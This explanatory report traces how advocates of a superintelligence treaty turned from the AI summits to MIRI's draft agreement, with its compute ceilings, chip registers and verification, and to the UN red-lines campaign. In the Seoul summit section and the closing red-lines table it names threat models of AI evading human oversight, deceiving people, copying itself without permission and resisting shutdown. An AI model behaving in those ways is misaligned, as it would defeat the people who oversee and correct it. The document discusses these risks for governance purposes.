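# How advocates of a superintelligence treaty moved from AI summits to draft agreements, parliaments and the UN, 2025 to 2026

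## How the AI summits stopped serving treaty advocates, 2024 to 2026

Superintelligence means artificial intelligence that outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Several of the largest AI companies are trying to build it, and a loose coalition of researchers, campaigners and legislators wants governments to stop them through a binding international agreement. Some want an outright ban, while others want a halt until scientists judge that work can safely continue, or firm limits on the most dangerous kinds of development. The term "treaty advocates" covers all of them.

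In November 2023 the British government gathered ministers and company heads at Bletchley Park for a summit on AI safety, which gave treaty advocates an obvious place to make their case. Further summits followed in Seoul (May 2024), Paris (February 2025) and New Delhi (February 2026). By the New Delhi summit, governments had stopped mentioning catastrophic risk in their joint text, and the advocates were putting much of their effort into draft treaties, national parliaments and the United Nations.

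Advocates of a halt fear that people will lose control of AI. Developers train modern AI systems on data instead of writing their behaviour line by line, so they cannot be certain what a system will do in an unfamiliar situation. They can correct a weak system's mistakes, but a system that plans better than its makers might evade correction, and a serious mistake could then be permanent. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath (2026) quoted the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, on the worst case: "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control over advanced AI systems". Hunt, a Labour peer and former minister, blamed a race in which each company speeds ahead because its competitors do. By that reasoning, a company or country that stopped alone would only fall behind, so advocates want an agreement among states.

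Many of their proposals set limits on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as the multiplication of two decimal numbers. A common estimate for large language models is C ≈ 6ND, where C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Processing each token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how the parameters should change takes about four more. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training data therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would take about 17 days to train it. An inspector can count chips and measure a building's power draw, but has no comparable way to measure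 a model's intelligence. However, as training methods improve, developers can get the same ability from fewer operations, so a fixed limit allows more capable models over time.

### What a signature commits a government to

A treaty binds the states that consent to it, usually by signing and then ratifying it. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, they must carry it out in good faith, and a serious breach gives the other parties grounds to suspend or end it. Those other parties may also demand reparation or take countermeasures. No world police force enforces treaties, and an international court can hear a dispute only if the states have accepted its jurisdiction. Arms treaties therefore often include their own provisions for verification, which means checking whether each party complies. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, inspectors visit chemical plants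 in member states.

A summit declaration states governments' intentions but is not legally binding. A government that breaks it loses some credibility but faces no legal claim. Domestic law binds companies and individuals within a state's reach, and courts can punish a breach with a fine or prison. The UK Parliament could forbid Google DeepMind to train a superintelligence in London, but it would have little hold over a laboratory in California or Hangzhou. An international halt would need both a treaty to oblige states to act and domestic laws to oblige the companies that run the chips.

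Campaigners and funders call the steps by which an activity is supposed to achieve its goal a "theory of change". For a treaty advocate at the summits, the steps would be roughly these. Governments first acknowledge together that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Officials and scientists then define measurable thresholds at which a model becomes too dangerous. Governments next agree on what must happen when a developer reaches a threshold, and finally they make that agreement binding. No government ever signed up to all of these steps, but the summit texts can be compared with them.

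### The wording from Bletchley to New Delhi

The first step was the UK government's *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). In it, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models, and mentioned "unintended issues of control". A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety* graded the wording B+ and hoped that "stronger treaties or international agreements with teeth" would follow. The signatories did not promise any. They asked one another to consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation and accepted that their national policies might differ.

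The governments at Seoul produced several texts, all included in the Australian Government's *Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). On 21 May the leaders of ten countries and the EU called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals" but described no catastrophe. The next day ministers from 27 countries and the EU were more specific. They recognised that "severe risks" could come from a model able to give meaningful help to non-state actors seeking chemical or biological weapons, or from one able to evade human oversight by circumventing safeguards, manipulating and deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without human permission. They planned to identify thresholds at which risks would be severe without adequate safeguards, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the summit in France.

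The word "catastrophic" had already gone by May 2024, nine months before Paris. The ministers had replaced it with a description concrete enough to test a model against, which is arguably more useful to a treaty drafter than the adjective. This was the second step of the chain, or at least the start of that step. But the wording was weak ("plan", "ambition"), and no minister undertook to stop a model that crossed a threshold. China, an important missing signatory, attended the ministerial meetings but stayed out of the agreements, according to MLex (2024), a regulatory news service.

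The proposals never came. The French organisers had renamed the event the AI Action Summit, and CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* interpreted the change as a shift from safety towards adoption of the technology. A week before the summit, Transformer's *Leaked* published a draft of the closing statement, dated 30 January 2025, and noted that it neither mentioned the Seoul thresholds nor included a plan to develop them later. The final text was the same as the draft. Transformer also reported that the summit's chief organiser, Anne Bouverot, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction" for which there was "no evidence".

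The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published that text with its list of signatories, which included 58 states, among them China and India, plus the EU and the African Union Commission. The first of their six priorities was "promoting AI accessibility to reduce digital divides". The word "safe" still appeared in a list of adjectives, between "ethical" and "secure". The signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the voluntary commitments made there, and undertook to keep addressing one named risk, that of AI to "information integrity", meaning false or manipulated content. They no longer mentioned weapons or loss of control. They also reaffirmed a commitment to start a Global Dialogue on AI governance and an independent scientific panel under the UN's Global Digital Compact, so the Paris text itself pointed to the UN as a place where governments might take up the subject.

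The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign. The US government gave no exact reason, but Vice President JD Vance told the delegates, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety". Shivaram (2025) included the recording in *Vice President Vance lays out AI vision very different from Biden administration's*, broadcast on the American network NPR. Britain's stated objection was nearly the opposite. According to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, a government spokesperson said that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". Five months later, Twycross (2025), a minister, gave the same two grounds almost word for word in a letter to a fellow peer. Downing Street denied that it had followed the Americans, but there was some reason to doubt this. Michael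 Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body on technology and society, told the BBC that he found it hard to see what in the statement the government disagreed with.

The declaration from the New Delhi summit a year later moved further from safety. The text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) opens its substantive part with "Democratizing AI Resources", meaning cheaper and wider access to computing infrastructure and AI tools, and then turns to economic growth. It never uses the words "risk" or "safety", but uses "voluntary" ten times. The earlier concern survives only in a short passage on "secure, trustworthy and robust AI", which includes a weaker version of a line from Bletchley. Governments affirmed in 2023 that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" was especially urgent, whereas in 2026 they noted that "deepening our understanding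 of the potential security aspects remains important".

Ninety countries endorsed this text, including the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Russia, as did the EU and a UN agricultural fund. The United States had not changed its position. Michael Kratsios, who led the US delegation, said at the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI", as IANS's *US rejects global AI governance, pushes sovereign stack at Delhi summit* (2026) reported. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) inferred that Washington may support cooperation so long as it is voluntary and creates no formal structures. The number of endorsing countries had roughly tripled over four summits, probably in part because the texts had lost almost all the content that a treaty could use.

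### How the advocates took it

Andrea Miotti, who heads the British campaign group ControlAI, told Transformer before the Paris summit that the draft was "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk" and contained nothing about superintelligence. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and AI safety campaigner, called the omission of catastrophic risk "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude". Transformer took up his remark in an editorial, *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*, which demanded an end to "polite summit declarations and non-binding commitments". In *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote "It's over" about the summits, which he said had been perhaps the most promising thing happening towards international coordination.

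Max Tegmark, the physicist who founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, explained the failure differently. He told Davies (2025), in *Devoid of any meaning*, that countries had not signed because the text was weak. This fits Britain's official reason but does not fit the United States well, since Vance had come to Paris to argue for less regulation and would presumably have liked a stronger text even less. Tegmark had not given up on the summit format either, and wanted the next one to "reset the conversation".

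Other observers doubted that the loss was permanent, or did not consider it a loss. Wildeford (2025), in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, pointed out that the consensus on AI had changed in each of the previous four years and that such sweeping swings rarely last. MacCarthy (2025), in *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, welcomed the demotion of existential risk. Yet the summit offered little to people mainly concerned with present-day harm. David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute, whom Davies also interviewed, thought the statement inadequate on "real-world risks and harms" such as bias and threats to privacy.

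At New Delhi the advocates' tone was cooler, and in some cases more patient. Russell called the commitments "not completely inconsequential" and urged countries to build binding legal commitments on them (Khaleej Times, *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'*). Mark Brakel, policy director at the Future of Life Institute, said that delegates had discussed loss of control and other dangers "in the corridors with greater urgency than ever", but that none of it reached the official outcome (BOOM, *India's AI Summit Was a Trade Fair Dressed in Sanskrit*).

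Hunt's article, published the same week, shows how the advocates' use of a summit had changed. He told the policymakers in New Delhi to "take note", but he asked the British government to lead an effort for an international moratorium. He argued that an arms race in superintelligence endangers the racers too, because they could lose control of military systems with embedded AI. He also argued that states had managed hard agreements before, including a nuclear treaty in the 1980s and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which 98% of countries have ratified.

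The precedents show that rivals can agree on dangerous technology, but they are less encouraging about AI. Governments did not expect large economic gains from the chemical weapons they gave up, whereas Hunt himself complained that nations "desperately compete to secure investment from the AI companies".

### Dating the shift

Some advocates were already working outside the summits before the Paris summit failed them. Campaigners had circulated draft treaties since 2023, well before the draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research organisation. ControlAI began approaching UK legislators in December 2024, two months before Vance spoke in Paris. The dates alone don't show whether its staff foresaw what Paris would bring or would have gone to Parliament whatever the French did. They could have foreseen it, because the Seoul leaders had already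 used the name "AI Action Summit" in their declaration of May 2024.

Advocates kept making requests of the summits. The Future of Life Institute (2025) addressed recommendations to President Macron four days before the Paris summit opened. A year later, Aguirre and Tegmark (2026) wrote to the New Delhi summit on the institute's behalf and asked for joint mechanisms to evaluate "extreme-risk AI capabilities", a request that would have fit in at the Seoul summit. The change in how official texts treated severe risk can be dated with some confidence to the months between May 2024 and February 2025. Advocates shifted their emphasis more slowly, beginning before Paris, and the shift was clear by the time of New Delhi.

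The shift can be defended as a sound way to reach a treaty, though it can also be seen as a retreat to places with little power to deliver one. In its favour, the summits offered less than their early admirers hoped. The host chose the agenda, and with so many governments involved, the texts tended towards what none of them objected to. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) forecast little progress on governance from New Delhi and described smaller and regional gatherings as more promising. Legislators can question ministers week after week and change their own country's law, and a finished draft treaty saves months if an accident suddenly makes governments want one. States have also made treaties without the great powers. The Ottawa Treaty on landmines, which Hunt cites with approval, came into force even though the United States, Russia and China have never joined.

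The landmine example also supports the other side, because a landmine ban does some good in every country that accepts it, whereas a halt to superintelligence fails if the countries with the chips stay out. BOOM puts the joint share of the United States and China at roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure. Treaties also have to be negotiated by governments. At Bletchley the advocates' concerns had reached a text that both Washington and Beijing accepted, and a backbencher's signature or a bill without government support cannot by itself achieve that. On this view the campaigners went to the people who would listen rather than to those who make the decision. The UK government's move in December 2026 to put AI safety at the top of its G20 agenda for 2027 could support either view, depending on whether pressure from below contributed to it.

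## MIRI's draft agreement to halt work towards superintelligence

In November 2025, nine months after the Paris summit, four researchers at MIRI in Berkeley published a draft international agreement, something the summits had never produced. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains fifteen articles under which states would halt progress towards superintelligence until it could safely continue, which the researchers thought might take decades. It also includes notes on their reasoning and on precedents from arms control. No government had asked for the draft, and the researchers acknowledged that the political will to adopt it did not exist.

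Superintelligence is hard to define in terms that officials can apply. Article II of the draft calls an AI superintelligent if it is capable enough to "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity", but nobody could safely test a model against that standard. The parties would therefore assume that a developer is trying to build superintelligence if it exceeds the agreement's limits without authorisation. Those limits apply to things that officials can count or watch, namely computing operations, chips and the work of researchers.

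### Two countries in charge

Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did nothing about the rest of the world, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. The agreement therefore starts with the United States and China but has to cover all other countries too.

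The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could later admit others. The Council decides by consensus, so each member has a veto. A Coalition Technical Body under the Council collects the registers of chips, reviews training plans and proposes changes to the technical limits. The other parties have the same duties but far less say. They may recommend amendments, but the Council can ignore their recommendations, and amendments take effect once the Council's members agree, without a vote of the other parties.

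Taiwan poses a special difficulty because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips and Beijing does not recognise Taiwan as a state. The drafters suggest that Taiwan follow the approach it already takes to nuclear material. It is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty but considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits international inspectors.

### What developers could still train

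Developers first train a model on a very large body of data (pre-training) and then usually adjust it in smaller rounds of training (post-training). The agreement sets a lower ceiling for post-training and counts any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training.

| Training compute in FLOP | Pre-training | Post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No oversight | No oversight |
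| 10²² to 10²³ | Report and approval | Report and approval |
| 10²³ to 10²⁴ | Report and approval | Ban |
| Above 10²⁴ | Ban | Ban |

Before a run that needs approval, the Technical Body must receive the code, the data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors must then both approve the run in writing at the facility. The developer may use only methods on an approved list. During the run, the Technical Body can ask for copies of the unfinished model and order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities. It can also make exceptions, even above 10²⁴ FLOP, for activities it considers safe, such as work on self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

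The ceiling is well below the training compute of the most advanced models of 2025. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 existing models above it, and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art, was trained with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The ceiling is also a tenth of the 10²⁵ threshold in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill in the US Congress. The drafters would have preferred to limit what models can do, but no one can reliably predict a model's abilities before training. They therefore used compute as a proxy and chose a cautious limit. As a precedent for setting a ceiling below current practice, they cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

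### Finding and housing the chips

A limit on operations would be hard to enforce if governments did not know where the chips were. The agreement measures computing capacity against the H100, a chip that Nvidia sells for data centres, and covers any cluster with the capacity of more than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, compares such a cluster to that of a well-funded university laboratory. The threshold of 16 follows from the limits on training. At about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second per chip, 16 H100s reach 10²² FLOP in a week but need two years to reach 10²⁴. The owner of a small unmonitored cluster could therefore train small models freely but would struggle to train a forbidden one.

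Each party would have 120 days to find every covered cluster on its territory and bring it into a declared facility. It would also have to give the Technical Body a register of the chips, update it every 90 days and announce any transfer 14 days ahead. Large data centres could stay in place and in private hands, but owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a monitored building and use them remotely. A broken chip would count as working until officials certified its destruction.

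Authorities would find larger clusters faster. A site with more than 10,000 H100s has a visible footprint, gives off a lot of heat and needs its own electrical infrastructure, since one H100 draws about as much power as an average American home. Scher and colleagues expect authorities to start monitoring such sites on the first day. They expect authorities to use sales records, interviews with technicians and physical inspections to find clusters above 1,000 chips within ten days and above 100 within a hundred days. Their timetable allows two years for clusters of between 16 and 100 chips, but the article itself allows only 120 days, so a state could search in good faith and still be in breach for more than a year.

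New chips are easier to track than old ones. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC manufactures almost all of the advanced processors in them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that the most advanced processors require. The parties would stop production at any plant that inspectors could not monitor. The Council could also cap annual output, so that no state could stockpile chips and then leave the agreement.

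### Limits on research

Better algorithms also improve models, so Article VIII restricts research. It covers methods that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for training a model across scattered sites, and improvements in AI chips and their manufacture. The Technical Body would divide this work into "controlled" research, which it would monitor, and "banned" research, which no one in a member state could carry out, fund, publish or teach. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain legal.

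To check compliance, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where former specialists work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. MIRI thinks this may be feasible because there are few specialists. It estimates that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. It admits that a handful of people pursuing a different approach on ordinary computers would be much harder to notice.

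### Verification, breaches and outsiders

Inspectors would determine what the chips at declared facilities were doing. They could install cameras, measure power and heat, or rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results match. They could also slow the connections between chips, because training a model needs far more traffic between chips than running a finished one (inference). If inspectors could not tell what a set of chips was doing, the operator would have to switch it off.

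To find undeclared sites, the agreement relies mainly on the American and Chinese intelligence services, which would search independently, and on whistleblowers, to whom the parties would offer asylum. A party that suspects a hidden site can request a challenge inspection, and the host must open the site within 24 hours of the Council calling for one. But the Council must decide by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection on its own soil. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this article, a challenge inspection instead goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's Executive Council vote against it. The consensus rule would apparently also let either country veto a finding that it had broken the agreement.

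Under Article XII, any party may take "protective actions" without the Council's permission if it has credible evidence that someone, inside or outside the agreement, is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the limits. Except in an emergency, it should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, it may sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the data centre, provided the action is proportionate and stops once the danger has passed. The other parties promise not to retaliate, and the Council reviews the action.

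Scher and colleagues base this article on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, and they cite precedents such as the Israeli and American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. The legal basis is weak. Article 51 applies "if an armed attack occurs", and governments have long disagreed about how far it permits force before one. The members of a treaty also cannot sign away the rights of a country that never joined it. The strikes on Iran are good evidence that governments will use force against a technology they fear, but they do not settle whether that force was lawful. Scher and colleagues also give a practical reason for including the article. They argue that an explicit threat deters better than an implied one, and that written conditions may restrain those who carry it out.

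Non-members would also lose access to AI chips and chipmaking equipment, while members could keep using chips under supervision. MIRI's *New Report*, the post announcing the draft, calls this access a "natural incentive" to join. Before leaving, a member must give 12 months' notice and either remove its covered chips or make them permanently inoperable. The drafters know that such clauses can fail, as when North Korea left the NPT and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

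### How the halt could end

The agreement has unlimited duration, and none of its fifteen articles sets a test for ending the halt. The Council would hold a review conference every three years. The accompanying report suggests some conditions for lifting the restrictions. Researchers in alignment, the study of how to make AI systems reliably pursue what people intend, would need a record of success over several years and an established consensus that their methods work for superintelligence. Governments would need strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored project to build it.

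Amendments require consensus in the Council, so either the United States or China could prolong the halt by refusing to let work resume. Scher and colleagues also warn that leaders who came to believe a covert project was close to success might abandon the agreement and build superintelligence themselves.

### A training run the size of GPT-4's

OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, which is twenty times the agreement's ceiling. If a company planned a new run of that size, its government would have to forbid it. The company could not expect an exemption, since those are meant for activities with little bearing on general ability.

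The company would also have trouble doing the run in secret. Ten thousand H100s, at 10¹⁵ operations a second each, perform 10¹⁹ operations a second and would finish in about 23 days, but authorities would be monitoring a site of that size from the agreement's first day. Sixteen chips, the most the company could keep outside a declared facility, would take about 40 years.

The company could instead cut the run by 95%, to just under 10²⁴ FLOP. Both countries' inspectors would still have to approve the run, and the company could use only approved methods. By the formula C ≈ 6ND, a model trained on 10 trillion tokens could then have at most about 17 billion parameters.

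Under the draft, OpenAI could keep running the original GPT-4 on monitored chips. It could train that model further with up to 10²³ FLOP (0.5% of the original compute), but would need approval to use more than 10²² FLOP. According to MIRI's summary, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, and GPT-4 was the first. All of them would stay in use, but developers could change them very little.

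### Why the limits would have to fall

The faster algorithms improve, the faster a fixed compute limit loosens. Scher and colleagues rely on an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, fitting GPT-4's abilities under 10²⁴ FLOP, a twentyfold saving, would take 2.7 years from the model's release, or until around the end of 2025. Fitting them under 10²² FLOP, where no one has to report anything, requires a 2,000-fold saving and would take 6.9 years, or until early 2030.

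The limit on unmonitored clusters would have to shrink at the same pace, from 16 chips to about five after one year and to one after two and a half years. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers, which the authors doubt is possible and consider wrong in any case.

Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven. The average rate, a threefold reduction each year, may also be too low. In December 2025 MIRI published a tentative analysis which suggested that developers might need 60 times less compute each year to match an ability that someone else had already reached. At that rate, matching GPT-4's abilities would take less than 10²⁴ FLOP after nine months and less than 10²² in under two years. With estimates as far apart as 3 and 60, it is very uncertain how long a given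 limit would hold.

The draft restricts research to slow this trend and lets officials revise the limits quickly. The Technical Body would test newly trained models to measure how capable a model can now be for a given amount of compute. If waiting would be dangerous, its Director-General could lower a threshold at once. But the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it, so a tightening that only one of the two powers wanted would not last longer than that.

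### Two earlier drafts

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which Andrea Miotti of ControlAI co-wrote, noted that few people had tried to draft anything concrete. Like MIRI's draft, it banned models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, MIRI's limit, set two years later, allowed models that would have needed nine times as much compute in 2023. Between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers would have had to show that they followed suitable safeguards. The 2023 treaty gave the United States and China no special role and would have taken effect once any two states ratified it. It asked states to report their own concentrations of hardware and left the inspection agency to later negotiations.

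In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the book's website, warns that its authors are not policymakers and are "not well-versed in international law". Shortly before the book came out, Aaron Scher presented a version of the draft in the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* and said the content might change.

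Some of the November text was already in the book's draft. The definitions in the book's *Article II*, for example, already treat further training of an older model as post-training. But the book's draft gave verification to a strong central authority, whereas the November text leaves most of it to the main powers and their intelligence services. MIRI also added the list of approved methods and a staged path to adoption, and renamed the treaty an "agreement", a mostly rhetorical change. Over two years, the drafts moved from a pact that any two countries could start to one run by two particular countries. The later text is more realistic about who controls the technology, but probably less attractive to other countries.

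### Why draft a treaty that no government has requested

The draft is partly meant to show that such an agreement is feasible. For nearly every article, Scher and colleagues name a treaty or law with a similar mechanism. For example, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already monitors nuclear sites with more than 1,400 cameras, and the American nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial power plant. They write that a precedent shows that governments can do something, but does not guarantee that it will work for AI.

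Writing out the articles also exposed gaps. In several places, a note in square brackets marks what an annex would have to supply, such as a precise definition of an AI chip. MIRI cites an estimate that chips which report reliably on their own use, even against a hostile state, would take two to five years to develop. Until then, inspectors would need continuous access to the buildings. MIRI spent much of 2026 on such problems. Its governance team's blog includes studies of how to limit connections between chips, how to monitor them without revealing private data, and how to catch an illegal training run spread across many small sites. This work fits MIRI's earlier research agenda, *AI governance to avoid extinction*, which proposed that governments first build an "Off Switch", the technical and legal means to stop AI development, and use it for a halt later.

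The drafters also want a text ready for a crisis. MIRI concedes in its summary that states lack the will to adopt the draft, but says this is "often true of many policies right up until it suddenly isn't". A near miss, a popular movement or a change of mind among policymakers might prompt fast action. The response to the Chernobyl accident in April 1986 offers some support for this view. Governments adopted two conventions, on early notification and emergency assistance, within five months, and their negotiators could build on guidelines that the IAEA had published in the two preceding years. But those conventions required much less of states than MIRI's draft would, since they obliged them to warn and help one another, not to close reactors.

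A crisis might also produce demand for something other than a treaty, such as tighter security at AI companies or a national programme to get ahead of rivals. MIRI seems aware of this, since in August 2026 its team published a framework for judging which "warning shots" would lead to an effective response. The draft's thresholds reflect the algorithms of mid-2025, so negotiators in 2028 could probably reuse its structure but would need new numbers.

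The authors do not expect governments to adopt the full text immediately. They outline a hypothetical scenario that starts with a joint US–Chinese declaration on responsible AI and early work on verification. The two governments would then set up secure channels between officials and notify each other before large training runs. They would not negotiate limits on training until the third stage, when they would also test ways to verify compliance.

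### Objections and replies

Critics of a halt often ask how anyone would catch a secret project. MIRI answers that large projects need thousands of chips and many people, and so leave traces in sales records, electricity use and gossip. This argument is fairly convincing for new data centres but less so for chips that have already gone missing. MIRI thinks smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. The argument is weaker still for inference, the running of existing models. The agreement mostly leaves inference alone because in August 2025 those models did not seem able to advance AI research substantially by themselves. Scher and colleagues warn that monitoring would become harder, perhaps impossible, if governments let capabilities grow much further before agreeing, which suggests that the draft will become less adequate the longer they wait.

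Others consider the limits too strict and would set the ceiling nearer to what has proved safe. Developers had trained models with about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by late 2025 without a catastrophe, and 16 H100s would need roughly a thousand years to match such a run. The drafters reply that no one knows where the danger begins, that a ceiling set too high could be fatal, and that some margin is necessary because algorithms will probably improve despite the ban.

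The restrictions on research have drawn criticism even from people who want international control of AI. Some of them would rather let developers slowly build up to the most powerful systems they can still control, and use those systems to work on alignment. In their view, MIRI's ban would slow the alignment research that is meant to end the halt. Scher and colleagues reply that such a plan might work, but that early systems may be too weak to solve alignment or too untrustworthy to work on it. They call relying on this plan "an irresponsible gamble". Defenders of the draft add that safety researchers could ask the Technical Body for more compute. Whether that would be enough depends on how hard alignment is, which neither side can demonstrate.

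A committee would decide exactly what Article VIII forbids, and in online discussion after publication a member of the team conceded that they did not yet have good answers on the details. A ban on publishing would also raise constitutional problems in the United States. The drafters' main precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment of its creation, but they acknowledge that the courts have never settled whether this violates the First Amendment.

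Another objection is that the agreement would concentrate power. It would gather AI hardware into fewer places, track researchers and let two governments set the rules for the world. Scher and colleagues accept that an authoritarian government could abuse these powers but think the present course is worse, because a company that built an aligned superintelligence might leave control of it to between one and ten people. That argument applies only if someone succeeds in aligning a superintelligence, and the case for the halt rests on the belief that developers are not on track to do so. It also offers little reassurance to countries without a seat on the Council. Scher and colleagues defend the two-power Council as a reflection of "geopolitical realities", while some other campaigners want middle powers to begin an agreement of their own.

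MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) argues that Washington and Beijing would put their rivalry aside and sign the agreement if they came to see superintelligence as a threat on the scale of a wartime enemy. It compares the agreement to past alliances between rivals: Athens and Sparta against Persia, Churchill and Stalin against Hitler, and the Chinese Nationalists and Communists, who suspended a civil war to resist Japan. By its account, it would be enough for one government to be fairly confident of the danger and the other to have serious doubts about continuing development.

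The comparison shows that enemies can cooperate even when it requires great sacrifice, but these alliances formed in very different circumstances. Persian, German and Japanese armies were already advancing when most of them took shape, whereas many officials doubt that superintelligence is dangerous or near, and companies in their own countries are building it. MIRI concedes in its post that the threat may not look clear or external, and expects it to become clearer. The alliances were also short. The Greek league cited in the post lasted two years, and the Chinese civil war resumed soon after Japan's defeat, while a halt might have to last for decades. Critics who have tested similar agreements in war games report that the agreements often broke down.

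### Whether officials have used the draft

MIRI has not reported that any government has taken up its draft agreement. Its May 2026 summary describes how states might come to adopt the agreement but mentions no official who has taken it up, and none of the posts that its governance team listed up to September 2026 announces that one has. MIRI would have had good reason to publicise any official interest, though civil servants can read or borrow from a draft without telling MIRI. In July 2026, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) republished the paper under the same title in the conference proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. The abstract still stated that the political will for such an agreement did not exist.

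## The Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations

On 22 September 2025, two months before MIRI published its draft, the Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa announced a broader appeal, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, at a UN meeting in New York. Its signatories wanted governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines, meaning specific AI uses or behaviours to be prohibited everywhere. Ressa spoke during the General Assembly's high-level week, when presidents and prime ministers gather, so her audience included people who could open negotiations.

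Three groups organised the call: the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) in Paris; The Future Society, a non-profit that advises governments on AI; and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which Stuart Russell founded. The work took seven months after the Paris summit. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, CeSIA's head and a lead organiser, later recalled that some of his team had thought ten days would be enough.

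The launch release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), listed more than 200 people and 70 organisations as signatories, including ten Nobel laureates and nine former heads of state or ministers. The organisers' website, Global Call for AI Red Lines, later listed over 300 people and 90 organisations. The signatories include Mary Robinson, the former Irish president; the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio; OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki; and the Chinese AI company Z.ai. They also include serving legislators, but only former heads of government.

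### What the signatories asked for

The call's signatories want an international agreement on red lines that are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". The organisers say on their website that a treaty would harmonise the rules, national regulators would license advanced systems and punish violations, and an international body modelled on the IAEA would check compliance.

Their own timetable was more modest. They hoped that by the end of 2026 either the General Assembly would pass a resolution welcoming a set of red lines and inviting negotiations, or a group of willing states would start talks on a binding treaty. Even if the plan had fully succeeded, governments would only have begun negotiating by then and would have had no binding rules to enforce.

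Red lines also differ from a ban on superintelligence. MIRI's draft would stop developers from training larger models regardless of what those models did, but under red lines a company could keep building more capable systems as long as none crossed a line. The signatories warn that AI "could soon far surpass human capabilities" and that people may lose control of it, but they do not ask governments to prohibit such AI. The website instead gives ten examples of what governments might prohibit.

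| Suggested line | What governments would prohibit |
|---|---|
| Nuclear command | Giving AI launch authority or critical command decisions |
| Autonomous weapons | Weapons that kill without meaningful human control |
| Surveillance | Social scoring and mass surveillance |
| Impersonation | Systems that pass themselves off as human |
| Children's safety | Generating child abuse material or manipulating minors |
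| Mass persuasion | Manipulating large populations with superhuman persuasion |
| Cyberattacks | Uncontrolled release of agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Deploying systems that help people develop them |
| Self-replication | Developing or deploying systems able to copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation |
| Termination | Developing systems that people could not shut down at once after losing control |

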